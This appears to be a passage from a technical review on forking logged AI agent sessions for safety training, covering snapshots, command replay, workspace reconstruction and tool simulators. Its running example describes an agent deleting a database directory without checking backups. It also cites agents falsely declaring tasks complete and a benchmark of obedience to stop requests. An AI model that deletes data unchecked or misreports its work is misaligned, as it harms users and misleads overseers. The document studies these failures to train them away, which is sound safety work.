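*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent's context and files do not match. The system lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint, which restores both the context and the working directory, and take along a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with this system and 62.2% when it could not rewind. Success fell to 43.9% when rewinding restored the context but not the files, and was 65.9% when it restored the files but not the context. These experiments involved no training, but a developer who forks only the conversation puts the model in the same position as the agents whose context was restored without their files.

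Belayer's snapshots also leave out remote services, folders on the host machine, hardware devices and connections to programs outside the container. This is harmless in Belayer's own setting, because its sandbox prevents the agent from writing outside the container. But production agents are often deployed to change things elsewhere, for instance to push code, send messages or update customer records.

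AgentRewind has a narrower scope. Zhuang and colleagues restore only the files in the agent's working directory, and they skip `.env` files, which often hold passwords, and the contents of `.git`, where Git keeps a project's history. Skipping passwords is sensible for privacy, but these exclusions mean that rewinding cannot undo an agent's mistake if it overwrites a password file or destroys a project's history. A safety developer would want to fork episodes at such mistakes.

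### What snapshots cost

Saving a snapshot takes time and storage while the session runs. Zhou and colleagues measured the time on a batch of 128 training episodes with a 1% chance of failure at each step. They compared saving after every action with an adaptive rule that saves only when the work at risk from a crash outweighs the expected delay.

| Storage | Rule | Snapshots | Average time per snapshot | Increase in total running time |
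|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | After every action | 1,143 | 39 s | 277% |
| Hard disk | Adaptive | 46 | 14 s | 22% |
| Solid-state drive | After every action | 674 | 7 s | 12.5% |
| Solid-state drive | Adaptive | 179 | 5 s | 2.1% |

The increases are relative to a run without failures or snapshots, so they include time lost to crashes. The hard-disk set-up also used a slower method of storing container files. When the system saved after every action on the solid-state drive, about 98% of the time spent saving overlapped with the time the model spent generating output. If the same held in production, users would barely notice the snapshots.

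Storage could be the bigger obstacle. Suppose each snapshot takes 100 MB. A million sessions of 40 steps would then need 4 petabytes, nearly all of it for sessions that nobody will fork. Belayer avoids the problem by deleting its snapshots when episodes end, but a developer who finds the interesting sessions weeks later would need to have kept them. Its adaptive rule doesn't help either, because it estimates the risk of a crash rather than the chance that a moment will be worth training on. A better rule for safety would be to save a snapshot just before any command that deletes, overwrites or sends something. At one such command per session, the same million sessions would need 100 terabytes. This rule would save a snapshot before step 41, but not before a lapse that involves no such command, such as telling the user that a backup works without having checked.

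Combining the two methods saves more. BunshinRL, the system by Huang and colleagues, stores only the changes tool calls have made since the previous snapshot. It also takes no snapshot at some steps and restores them by replaying commands from the nearest earlier snapshot. With a snapshot at step 35 of the invented session, a developer would replay five commands to reach the fork point instead of 40.

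Training adds a separate overhead because one restored state has to be forked into eight or sixteen. Copy-on-write keeps this overhead low. The forks share the same memory and files, and the system makes a private copy of a piece only when a fork changes it. Huang and colleagues freeze the workspace briefly and copy only the list of processes and the tables that locate their memory. Sixteen forks of a desktop environment used 10.0 GB of memory in total, compared with 17.8 GB under CRIU, which gives every fork its own copy. Each fork added about 0.5 GB rather than 1.0 GB, mostly for things the forks cannot share, such as display buffers.

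Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved even more time in *TimeTravelContainer*, which forks running chip-design programs that hold gigabytes of data in memory. Saving one such session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, while forking it took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. BunshinRL relies on an addition to the Linux kernel, but TimeTravelContainer runs without administrator rights, so it can be used on shared computing clusters.

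The memory savings shrink as the copies diverge. Six copies of the larger design at first used 72% less memory than six separate sessions. After each had run some checks and edits, the saving fell to 34%, and with only two copies it was 24%. Thirty-step continuations that each rewrite a lot of data would save less than the initial figures.

These fast forks start from a container that is still in memory, but a production session from last month no longer is. To fork from logs, the developer first has to restore the session by loading a stored snapshot from disk, which is closer to the slow path in both comparisons. The one-second figure applies to making copies of the restored session. Guo and colleagues reduce the wait for the restore by starting the processes immediately and loading their memory as they need it.

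Neither system copies anything outside the workspace or container. When BunshinRL forks a workspace, it keeps connections between programs inside it but closes connections to outside servers, so each copy has to open its own. Huang and colleagues explain that a remote server cannot safely treat several branches as one client, and that duplicating a live connection could repeat operations with real effects. TimeTravelContainer likewise clones only the network state inside the container.

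### Replaying the commands

Tian and colleagues chose command replay for MiRL because a snapshot at every step would have taken too much storage. Their procedure starts a fresh container from the task's image and runs the logged commands in order up to the fork point, continuing only if each output exactly matches the recorded one. Any mismatch disqualifies the prefix. If every output matches, the model takes over in that container.

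Of 640 prefixes, 219 (34%) passed. Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to commands whose output depends on the time, randomness or the network. The prefixes that passed came from 189 different environments and were enough for a training run that reduced the targeted misbehaviour.

Long prefixes are more likely to fail under this rule. If each command has a 97% chance of reproducing its output, independently of the others, a prefix of ten commands passes 74% of the time, one of 40 commands 30%, and one of 100 commands 5%. The forks that pass therefore come disproportionately from early points and short sessions, while some of the most interesting mistakes happen late, after a long history.

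On the invented server, the check would probably fail at step 37. The compression job has been running since step 22, and the amount of free space depends on its progress. A replay runs the commands without the pauses in which the original model was writing, so the job has had less time and `df` might report 8 GB free instead of 9. The developer would have to discard the session because of a difference that is irrelevant to the decision at step 41.

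The check can also pass when it should fail, because it compares only what the commands printed. A command that installs a package quietly may fetch a newer version on replay and still print nothing. If the developer had to guess the disk's original contents and left `/mnt/backup` full when it was originally empty, steps 37 to 40 would all still match, because none of them read the directory's contents. If the user edited a file by hand during the session, the log of the agent's commands does not record the edit.

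Exact matching is stricter in one respect than a fork needs. Li and colleagues' definition of a successful restoration requires the same distribution of outcomes, so an environment can be random and still be restorable. For such environments, the developer can run the replay several times and keep an attempt in which every output matches the log. This is statistically sound if the environment starts in the same state and works the same way as before, because anything the log does not show will vary as it could have in the original session. The number of attempts needed grows as matches get rarer. Repeating the replay does not help if a website has changed since the original session.

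### What the discarded sessions have in common

Tian and colleagues warn that discarding prefixes from unpredictable environments may bias the training data. The discarded states get no weight in the restart distribution. The bias could be serious for safety training, because background jobs, remote services and other people working on the same system make outputs hard to reproduce and also create many of the situations in which an agent can do lasting harm. The remaining sessions will tend to involve an agent working alone on local files. A model trained on those might learn to look inside a directory before deleting it, but not to wait for a running job or check whether a colleague is using the database.

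MiRL itself shows a sign of this loss. Tian and colleagues started with 80 prefixes for each of the eight kinds of misbehaviour they trained on. When they later measured how often the model still misbehaved in situations it had not trained on, they covered only the four kinds with enough prefixes left after the check. A developer can likewise count the surviving prefixes for each type of hazard, and take snapshots for the types where replay leaves too few.

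The 34% rate is also probably optimistic for real use, because a user's own server lacks the clean starting image that every benchmark task has. State is easier to restore for agents in provider-hosted containers, because the provider can keep the image.

Xu and colleagues instead use replay to find out what happens when a program summarises an agent's history. They repeat the recorded tool calls on a code repository up to the first point at which the summariser would act. The agent then continues live, with the summary in place of the old messages, and they compare the result with the original run. Their selection is the opposite of MiRL's: it drops short sessions, because only runs of more than 100 messages contain a fork point. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this left 678 of 1,041 runs.

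AgentRewind takes the earlier messages and tool results from the log and restores the files from its own saved versions, rather than repeating commands. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this avoids triggering outside effects again. If step 12 had sent an e-mail or charged a credit card, replaying it would do so a second time unless the sandbox blocked it, and with the network blocked the output would no longer match the record.

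### Checking the state itself

The Accio Team checks the state as well as the history. Its system either restores a snapshot, rebuilds a fixed starting state and replays the actions, or reconnects to a session that is still available. It accepts the result only if the state's fingerprints match. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the state, such as a checksum over all files, and it changes if the state changes. It would catch the quietly installed newer package, provided that it covers the place where packages are stored. The system also rejects a restoration if dependencies are missing, the environment has drifted, or repeating the actions has side effects.

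Rejecting a doubtful state is usually better than training on it, because a fault in the environment looks like ordinary output to a model. When Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error into the infrastructure, the model treated the error as part of the task and changed its plan without examining the real bug. A badly restored server could have a similar effect. If `/mnt/backup` is missing because the restoration failed, a model that tries to inspect it gets an error and may do no better than a model that doesn't check. For this reason, the Accio Team also separates infrastructure failures from model failures and does not score the infrastructure failures.

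But strict fingerprints bring back the bias towards predictable environments, because a checksum over the whole disk changes when a log file gains one line. The developer has to decide which differences matter. On the invented server, that means recognising in advance that the contents of `/mnt/backup` matter and the size of the log files does not.

Comparing outcomes avoids that decision. If a developer restores randomly chosen sessions at their midpoints and lets the same model version finish them, the average success rate should match that of the original sessions. A clear gap would show that something is wrong with the restoration. Xu and colleagues report figures of roughly this kind for 140 web tasks. The agent succeeded on 43 tasks when it began from the start and on 48 when it began after a replay of the early part of a recorded run. They attribute the gain to the replay, but a difference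 of five tasks could be chance. A developer needs many sessions for this test and can't use it to check a particular server.

### What a session log has to contain

Most of these methods must be set up before the session. Belayer, BunshinRL and TimeTravelContainer require the agent to work in a container the developer controls. The Accio Team's method requires its proxy, declared rewrites and fingerprints. Tian and colleagues' method requires no special equipment during the session, only a complete record of commands and outputs and a clean copy of the starting state.

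Zhuang and colleagues attach their recorder to an agent program's model calls and tool calls, and adapting it to a new program took only 150 to 300 lines of code. The recorder stores the messages, settings, tool definitions and response for every model call, and the arguments, result and any error for every tool call. Each record also identifies the versions of the working directory before and after the call. Months later, a developer could use such a log to find step 41 and restore the project files as they were before or after it, but not the compression job or anything outside the working directory.

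Ordinary monitoring keeps much less. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools follow, has conventions for recording the activity of generative AI systems. In the versions published in 2025, a standard record includes the model's name, the number of tokens, the name of the tool and any error. Software should record the text of messages, the system instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls only if the operator turns this on, because they may be sensitive and very large. The conventions have no field for a snapshot of files or processes. With the default settings, the record of step 41 would show that the agent used its command-line tool and how long the call took, but not that the command was `rm -rf /data/pg_old`. A developer could not find the mistake by searching the records or replay the steps that led to it.

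Coding agents keep fuller records, including commands and their outputs, because they need the conversation to resume a session. But as with Claude Code, these logs don't include a full copy of the disk the agent worked on.

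## Rebuilding state that the log never recorded

A developer whose log contains only commands and outputs, with no snapshot or starting image, has to infer the rest of the environment. Language models can do this well enough that other models can usually work in the reconstructed environment. It is harder to tell whether the reconstruction matches the user's machine in places the agent never inspected. The two most detailed studies, *Terminal-Universe* and the Trace2Eval project of Shi and colleagues, do not fork episodes, since they rebuild the workspace as it stood when the session began.

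### From a few recorded files to a whole workspace

*Terminal-Universe* uses logs from public collections of agent runs, not from a company's users. Its first stage goes through the recorded file operations in order and saves each existing file in the earliest version the agent saw. It leaves out files the agent created, so that the task is still undone. This stage copies text from the log instead of rerunning the agent's commands, as command replay does, so it needs no starting image.

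How much this stage recovers depends on which files the agent opened. An agent that edits many files reveals a lot about a project, but one that mostly runs shell commands, as in the disk clean-up, often reveals few file contents. In steps 37 to 40 the agent looked at sizes, names and dates, and displayed the contents of only one file, `/etc/cron.d/backup`, so this stage would recover only that file from the excerpt.

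In the second stage, a completion agent receives the partial workspace and the user's request, and creates the missing source files, settings and data. It is instructed to make the task "solvable, but NOT solved", with consistent names and a plausible structure. In workspaces from terminal sessions, the mean number of files rose from 2.9 to 22.4, so the completion agent created about seven in eight of the files.

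Finally, a judge agent inspects each workspace and decides whether it is sufficient, meaning that it has enough project-specific material for a capable agent to make a serious attempt at the task. A workspace can be sufficient even if it lacks packages that the agent could easily reinstall.

| Source of the logs | Workspaces judged | Sufficient after file replay | Sufficient after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
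| Terminal sessions | 38,294 | 40.2% | 93.5% |
| Software repositories | 1,900 | 20.1% | 77.1% |

These are large improvements, but the judge has no original to compare with. Qwen3.7-Max both filled the gaps and judged the result, so it may overlook the same omission twice. A manual check of 30 completed terminal workspaces found no leaked solutions, but eight contained substantial files or code that the task did not need. Extra files seldom matter in a programming exercise, but they could matter more on the invented server, where one might be a second copy of the database.

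*Terminal-Universe* acknowledges that completion can add common project files around what the log shows, but cannot recover project-specific content that the log never showed.

### What completion adds to training

*Terminal-Universe* tested whether completion helps training by having Qwen3.7-Max solve the recovered tasks in the rebuilt workspaces, then training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate the solutions. The scores below are success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

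| Training data for the smaller model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Solutions from workspaces with file replay only | 48.7 |
| Solutions from completed workspaces | 52.9 |

Both training sets had about 35,800 solutions, with the same teacher and recovered tasks, so the 4.2-point difference should come from the workspaces. Each score averages six test runs. The spread between runs was 3.5 points for the replay-only model and 1.4 for the other, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

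The gap arose partly because the teacher, when it found files missing, often recreated them before starting the task. The smaller model then partly learned to repair broken workspaces. That habit could be harmful in safety training, where an agent that finds `/mnt/backup` missing should try to find out where the backups are instead of creating an empty directory and continuing.

A second comparison shows a larger difference, but it changes both the teacher and the environment. Training on the original logs lowered the smaller model's average score across two agent programs from 47.0 to 36.7, while training on new solutions raised it to 52.1. The new solutions come from a stronger model than the agents that produced the logs, so the better teacher could account for most of the 15-point gap. The replay-only comparison is a cleaner measure of what a fuller workspace adds.

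The experiments also suggest that a fixed budget is better used on new workspaces than on more tasks or solutions for existing ones. Doubling the data with new workspaces raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0, while adding a second task or a second solution for each existing workspace raised it only to 53.8 and 53.9, respectively. The differences are about as large as the spread between runs, but they are consistent with the earlier argument that extra continuations cannot replace a variety of hazards. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning or measured safety.

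### Checking a rebuilt workspace against the log

Shi and colleagues build a benchmark of 129 tasks from logs of real use. They start with 20,000 anonymised coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concern code. One agent extracts the files that the log shows. Another writes the missing contents and must leave any visible part of a file unchanged. A third downloads public datasets and other resources that the log identifies. The system records which contents it observed, which it downloaded and which it inferred.

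Installed software needs separate treatment because a session can change it partway through. While replaying the log, the system therefore keeps two containers, one for the machine at the current step and one for its best estimate of the machine at the start. If the agent used a database client at step 5 and no earlier step installed it, the client must have been there from the beginning, so the system adds it to both containers. If the agent installed the client at step 20, the system adds it only to the current container, starting at that step.

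The system then runs the logged tool calls in order, and a language model compares each result with the recorded one. The replay score is the average:

$$\text{ReplayScore} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} m_t$$

Here, I is the set of calls with a scored comparison, and m_t is 1 if the two results for call t are identical and closer to 0 the more they differ. This is less strict than the exact-match rule of Tian and colleagues, since a `df` output that is off by a gigabyte would lower the score slightly instead of disqualifying the session. Agents use low scores to find and fix the files or software behind the mismatches, then restart the environment and replay the log again. They typically make up to three attempts, after which a person checks the result.

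The two headline results come from calibration samples, and neither describes the 129 tasks in the benchmark.

| Result | What it measures | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 82.6% | Rebuilt workspaces that human reviewers accepted | 38 of the 46 workspaces they could assess, out of 57 that needed files in a set of 100 sessions |
| 0.9175 | Mean replay score after repairs | 132 sessions from another set of 143 |

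Reviewers assessed only 46 workspaces, so the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 69% to 91%. If the 11 workspaces they did not assess were all bad, the rate would be 67%. The reviewers had no copy of the user's machine, so they compared the files with the request and the log. Shi and colleagues also report that some finished task packages lack core files even after human checks.

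The second sample excludes ten sessions that needed unsupported platforms or hardware and one with an incomplete assessment. Of the 132 that remain, 119 scored at least 0.8. The mean score before the repairs was 0.8192. Some improvement would be expected even if the environment became no more accurate overall, because the agents repair the same calls that determine the score. Claude Opus 4.6 also did both the rebuilding and the scoring.

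A smaller comparison, on 29 sessions, tested the full process against a simpler one that only repaired failures to start. With the full process, the mean score of the hardest sessions rose from 0.53 to 0.82, while that of the easiest fell from 0.99 to 0.93. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that repair helps most where large mismatches remain and can do harm elsewhere. But they classed sessions as hard or easy by their scores under the simpler process, so chance alone would tend to raise the hard sessions' mean and lower the easy sessions' mean.

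### What a perfect replay score leaves open

An average score can be high despite an important mismatch. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and one fails completely, the score is 0.975, even if the failed call is the one that displayed the backup schedule. A developer can address this by separately checking the calls relevant to the hazard.

Calls that the logged agent never made are a more serious problem, as they are in exact-match replay. Suppose the developer rebuilds three versions of the server that differ only in `/mnt/backup`.

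| Rebuilt `/mnt/backup` | Replay score, steps 37–40 | What a new agent sees if it lists the directory | Reward for deleting `pg_old` unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| A good copy from last night | 1 | A recent backup | 1 |
| A copy that broke off halfway | 1 | Apparently a recent backup | 0 |

All three get a perfect score. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{empty} \mid \text{log})}{P(\text{good copy} \mid \text{log})} = \frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{empty})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{good copy})} \times \frac{P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{good copy})}$$

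and the first factor on the right is 1, since steps 37 to 40 would have looked the same either way. The odds after the replay are the odds before it. They come entirely from what the rebuilding model assumes about servers in general.

Those assumptions tend to make the rebuilt environment safer than the original. A model that reads a nightly backup schedule and has to produce a plausible server is likely to put backups in the target directory. Suppose that would be right for 95 servers in 100, and the other five have no working backups. Those five sessions are the ones worth forking, but a model that always fills in the most likely contents would remove the hazard from them by giving all 100 servers working backups, and each rebuilt server would still look reasonable.

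The errors also mainly affect the more careful continuations. The replay score covers the path of the deployed agent, which never looked in the directory, but six of the eight new continuations do look. As training makes the model check more often, more of what it learns depends on files that another model invented.

Sometimes the missing information is in a later message or another session. If the user wrote at step 45 that the customer records were gone and there was no other copy, the developer can rebuild `/mnt/backup` as empty, as long as that message stays out of the prefix. Another session on the same server may have listed the directory. *Terminal-Universe* proposes merging several sessions from one workspace to recover more than any single session shows, although a developer would have to check that nothing changed between sessions.

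A developer could also measure how accurate the guesses are by taking sessions in which the agent first opened a file late, hiding that step and everything after it from the rebuilding model, and comparing the invented file with the real one. This would probably overestimate accuracy for files that nobody opened, because an agent usually opens a file after earlier steps have hinted at its contents.

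### From the start of the session to the middle

To fork at step 41, the developer also has to restore the effects of the first 40 steps. File edits are the easier part, because the developer can take each file as it stood after step 40 instead of at the start. Trace2Eval's current container already follows software changes step by step, although Shi and colleagues package only the starting state.

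Side effects that the log shows only in part are harder to rebuild. The compression job from step 22 has left some log files compressed, some untouched and probably one half-written, and the agent's log may not show which are which. If an upload at step 30 timed out, the remote service may have received all of the file, part of it or none. The same upload might succeed in a rebuilt environment, and the model would then continue from a history that contains a failure even though the file had uploaded. If a colleague changed something on the remote service during the session, the agent's log may not show that either.

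The state left by earlier work can greatly change an agent's behaviour. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started agents from the state left by an earlier agent that had wrongly declared the task complete. On a benchmark of software tasks, the success rates of five models were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start. The median inherited state on that benchmark already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so the remaining faults were small. The agents tended to accept the earlier work without checking it against the request.

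These were benchmark tasks with intact starting images, and the new agents did not see the earlier agent's history, whereas a forked model would. Even so, a reconstruction that leaves out half-finished work would probably be easier than the original. It could also remove the situations a safety developer wants to train on, where an agent might trust something, such as a backup job, merely because somebody has set it up.

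*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) forks real sessions partway through, but only in a limited form. It cuts 50 recorded developer sessions at ten points each to test whether models obey a request to stop. It restores a saved version of the repository instead of the exact files at the cut, and it blocks the tools the model would need to continue the task.

Projects that need a working environment mostly leave out sessions that depend on remote state. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, about 1%, into runnable tasks. It rejected sessions whose main result depended on deployments, private credentials or live services. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with 76,155 sessions from a deployed agent and finished with 281 tasks. It replaced private services with stand-ins where possible and rejected the task otherwise.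 Sampling and other quality filters account for much of the reduction in both projects, so these figures are not failure rates for reconstruction. But like exact-match replay, both projects lose sessions in which an agent's mistakes can affect other people.

### Sufficient for the task or faithful to the original

A rebuilt environment is sufficient if a capable agent can do the task in it. It is faithful if the agent's actions have the same results as they would have on the original machine. The judge in *Terminal-Universe* tests sufficiency. Trace2Eval's replay score measures faithfulness, but only along the path the logged agent took.

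Making an environment run can conflict with reproducing the user's machine. *TerminalWorld* (2026) rebuilds environments from public recordings of people's terminal sessions. An agent runs a solution based on each recording and repairs the environment after any error. This produced runnable environments for 5,035 tasks, which is what a benchmark needs. But if the user's machine had a fault, such as a broken backup job, the same procedure could repair that too.

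For training in programming skills, the rebuilt state often only has to support the task, not match the original, since a model can learn to debug in a project that never existed. But a safety reward can depend on a single fact about the environment, and getting that fact wrong can reverse the reward.

| Error in the rebuilt server | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| `builds` holds different files, all of them disposable as in the original | Little or none |
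| `/mnt/backup` holds an invented good copy | Unchecked deletion scores 1 instead of 0 |
| `/mnt/backup` is empty, but the original held a good copy | A harmless deletion scores 0 |
| The agent cannot read `/mnt/backup`, but originally could | Checking seems useless, so the model may learn to skip it |
| All of `builds` is disposable, but the live website ran from one of the builds | Clearing `builds` scores 1, although it would have taken the site down |

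With the invented backup, all eight continuations score 1, so the group provides no training signal. If the reward also favours short sessions, the two that delete `pg_old` at once score higher than the other six, and training reinforces the action that caused the real accident. The last row shows that training can also reinforce a harmful deletion in the continuations that seem careful. They avoid the known hazard by deleting `builds` instead, but the log has no more evidence about `builds` than about the backup.

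Some projects limit what the model may invent. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses logs that come with saved versions of the code repository, so mainly the installed software has to be inferred. A language model proposes tools that the session seems to have needed, and a simple program discards any whose name does not appear word for word in the session. This check would stop a model from adding a backup service that the session never mentions, but it would not determine what is in `/mnt/backup`, because the log mentions the directory without showing its contents.

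The contents should then count as unknown. On the invented server, assuming that a directory is empty is as much a guess as assuming that it contains files. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates environments instead of rebuilding them, likewise does not treat a missing entry as evidence that something is absent.

If the reward depends on an unknown, the developer can discard the fork or build several versions of it. Suppose half the groups get an empty `/mnt/backup` and half get a good copy. Where the copy is good, every continuation that frees the space scores 1 and the group has no effect on training. Where the directory is empty, continuations that check it first score higher than those that delete without checking. Training therefore favours checking even if the developer has the proportions wrong, because checking has almost no downside. If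 the agent could only ask the user, the proportions would matter again, and the developer can't get them from the log.

Such a fork is partly synthetic because the developer decides whether the deletion is disastrous. The ambiguous directory name, the clutter and the untested backup schedule come from the real session.

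## Supplying tool and user responses after the fork leaves the log

On the invented server, six of the eight continuations leave the log immediately by listing `/mnt/backup` at step 41. After that, the developer needs another source of tool results and user replies. A rebuilt environment can supply many of them, and a language model can write convincing versions of the rest. But a convincing response may still be wrong, and training can teach the agent to exploit such errors.

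### Which later log entries still apply

Part of the log after the fork point remains useful, because some of its events would have happened whatever the agent did. Suppose the log of the invented session continues as follows, but a forked continuation has listed `/mnt/backup` instead of deleting `pg_old`.

| Step | Logged entry | Does it apply to the continuation? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | `df -h /data` shows 221G free | No, because `pg_old` still takes up 212G |
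| 43 | `du -sh /data/logs` shows 11G, down from 14G | Roughly, if the model asks at about the same time and has left the compression job alone |
| 44 | The remote storage service refuses an upload: maintenance until 15:00 | Yes, until 15:00 |
| 45 | The user writes that the customer records are gone and there was no other copy | Not as a reply, but it is evidence that `/mnt/backup` held no usable copy |

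The maintenance is independent of the agent, so every continuation that contacts the storage service before 15:00 should encounter it. The free space at step 42 results from the deletion. Although the agent started the compression job, it did so before the fork, so every continuation inherits the job, which keeps running unless the model interferes.

Error messages can be hard to classify. A service may refuse a request with the same message whether it is down for planned maintenance or the agent has sent too many requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so leaving failures out altogether would not suit safety training.

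Even a command identical to one in the log can need a new result. A model that clears `builds` and runs `df -h /data` again should see about 70 GB free, not the 9 GB from step 37.

### Keeping chance events fixed

Some events, such as a storage outage, can affect rewards without depending on the model's actions. If the storage service is down in three of the eight continuations, the other five may score higher even though the model acted no better in them. The simplest remedy is to give all eight continuations the same independent events at the same times. Differences in reward within the group then reflect the model's actions. Events can vary between groups so that the model doesn't learn to expect one particular outage.

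It is harder when the model's action changes the odds of a chance event. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a form of counterfactual replay for this case. They treat each random outcome as the product of a fixed rule and hidden noise:

$$Y = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i given the situation and the action, and each g_i is an independent draw from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. Picking the outcome with the largest sum produces outcome i with probability exactly p_i. The method finds which noise values g_i are compatible with the logged outcome, then reapplies the rule with the same noise and the new action's probabilities.

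Suppose 10% of large uploads time out, and the logged one did. In a continuation, the model uploads a smaller file instead. If conditions are sampled anew, the smaller upload has its usual 5% chance of timing out. If the logged conditions are reused, the chance is 50%, because half of the conditions that stop a large upload would also stop a small one. If the logged upload had succeeded, reusing its conditions would guarantee that the smaller one succeeds too. Averaged over all sessions, the timeout rate for small uploads is still 5% when logged conditions are reused.

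This calculation works only if the developer knows the probabilities for both actions and nothing outside the record influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. It also assumes a noise rule that logged data cannot confirm, because other rules give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment, where they had the probabilities. A developer might know them for upload timeouts, but not for the contents of `/mnt/backup`. Developers also choose sessions that went badly, so always replaying the logged luck would distort training by teaching the model that uploads usually fail.

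Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much outcomes vary after an identical history in *Repair or Resample?*. They recorded teams of language-model agents on web tasks, replayed the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step, and let the agents continue live from there. A request that didn't match the record ended the replay. Across 536 failed runs, the original failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% when the agents repeated the whole task. Sharing a history removed only some of the variation, even with the model's sampling set to its least random.

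### Where a response can come from

A developer has five ways to deal with a call whose result the log doesn't settle.

| Option | Example on the invented server | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the call in the rebuilt environment | Listing the files in `builds` | The result is only as accurate as the rebuilt state |
| Reuse a logged result | Reading the backup schedule a second time | Something may have changed since |
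| Query a real service without changing it | Looking up a tool's documentation | The service may have changed since the session |
| Have a tool simulator write the result | Asking a monitoring service for past alerts | The result may be plausible and wrong |
| Stop the episode | Asking the hosting company to restore a disk | There is no final outcome to score |

A reasonable rule for combining them is to go through these steps in order:

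1. Run the call if everything it reads or changes is inside the rebuilt environment.
2. If it reads something outside, reuse the logged result of the same call, provided that neither the continuation nor the passage of time could have changed the answer.
3. If the log has no such result, query the real service, but only for information that has stayed the same since the session.
4. Simulate the remaining calls, including all writes to outside services, if a wrong response could not reverse the reward.
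5. If it could, build several versions of the unknown fact, as in the case of `/mnt/backup`, or stop the episode.

The simulator also has to keep track of writes. If the model uploads a file to a simulated storage service and lists the folder ten steps later, the file should be there. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, describes one solution, which is to give each simulated environment a small database and turn tool calls into queries to it.

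Stopping an episode is the safest option for accuracy, but it can remove the training signal. Suppose the developer discards every continuation that lists `/mnt/backup`, because the contents are unknown. Only the two that delete `pg_old` remain, and because they get the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Giving the stopped continuations a reward of zero would be no better, because training would no longer favour checking over deleting.

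No continuation should write to a live system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the harms developers want to study, such as leaks or damaging changes, could then happen during the study. Training increases this danger because it repeats the job many times. If it ran eight continuations from each of 1,000 forks, and one continuation in four mistakenly deleted something, it would carry out 2,000 real deletions, long after the user asked for the job to be done once. Even read-only access needs care, since opening a message can mark it as read and a search query can send a customer's name to another company.

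### OpenAI's tool simulator

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the study behind OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates, includes an experiment that tested a combination of these options on about 120,000 real Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The deployed policy was GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A turn covers everything the agent does in response to one user message, so it can include many tool calls.

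The simulator had four aids:

- **The original session.** It could repeat a logged result for an identical call and adapt one for a similar call. This also let it reproduce temporary failures.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** It could run commands in a container with the right version of the code, including files that Git did not track, as long as the commands needed no network or outside state.
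- **A database of past tool calls and results.** It could look up what a tool's output usually looks like in other sessions.
- **Read-only access to network services.** It could check what a network call would probably have returned.

To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up.

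The 49.5% supports mixing sources of responses, because the simulator that achieved it could run real code and consult real services. The 11.6% is closer to what a language model achieves from the prefix alone. The sessions were also favourable, because they involved only OpenAI employees and came from a subset with the full state of the code, which an outside user's server would rarely provide. The simulator had to be convincing for only one turn. The researchers also used agents to tune the prompts over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and the discriminator, so a discriminator based on another model might notice flaws that this one missed.

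The paper notes that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. That is when a safety fork most needs the session, because a continuation that avoids the logged mistake often takes such a path.

A simulated result can also look real and still be wrong. An empty `/mnt/backup` and one with last night's copy would look equally real to a discriminator. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes the more useful test of whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. By this test, a wrong file size in a directory listing is harmless, but an invented backup is a serious error. A developer could run the test on sessions that have snapshots by giving the same model the real result in one copy and the simulated result in another.

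OpenAI made a rougher comparison of this kind by having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched those in the real sessions to within the margin of error. Individual sessions can still contain errors even when the average rates match.

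If the developer knows the important fact, they can tell the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained for seven kinds of environment, including terminals and websites. Its prompt describes the starting state and can include instructions, for example that the disk has only 2 GB free and a certain installation must fail while unpacking. For the invented server, the developer could state that `/mnt/backup` is empty. Without that instruction, the simulator might show an empty directory in one continuation and a good backup in the next, and training on the group would again reward luck.

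### Simulated users

User replies go out of date in the same way as tool results. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who objects because an agent committed a code change too early. The objection makes no sense if a new agent waits.

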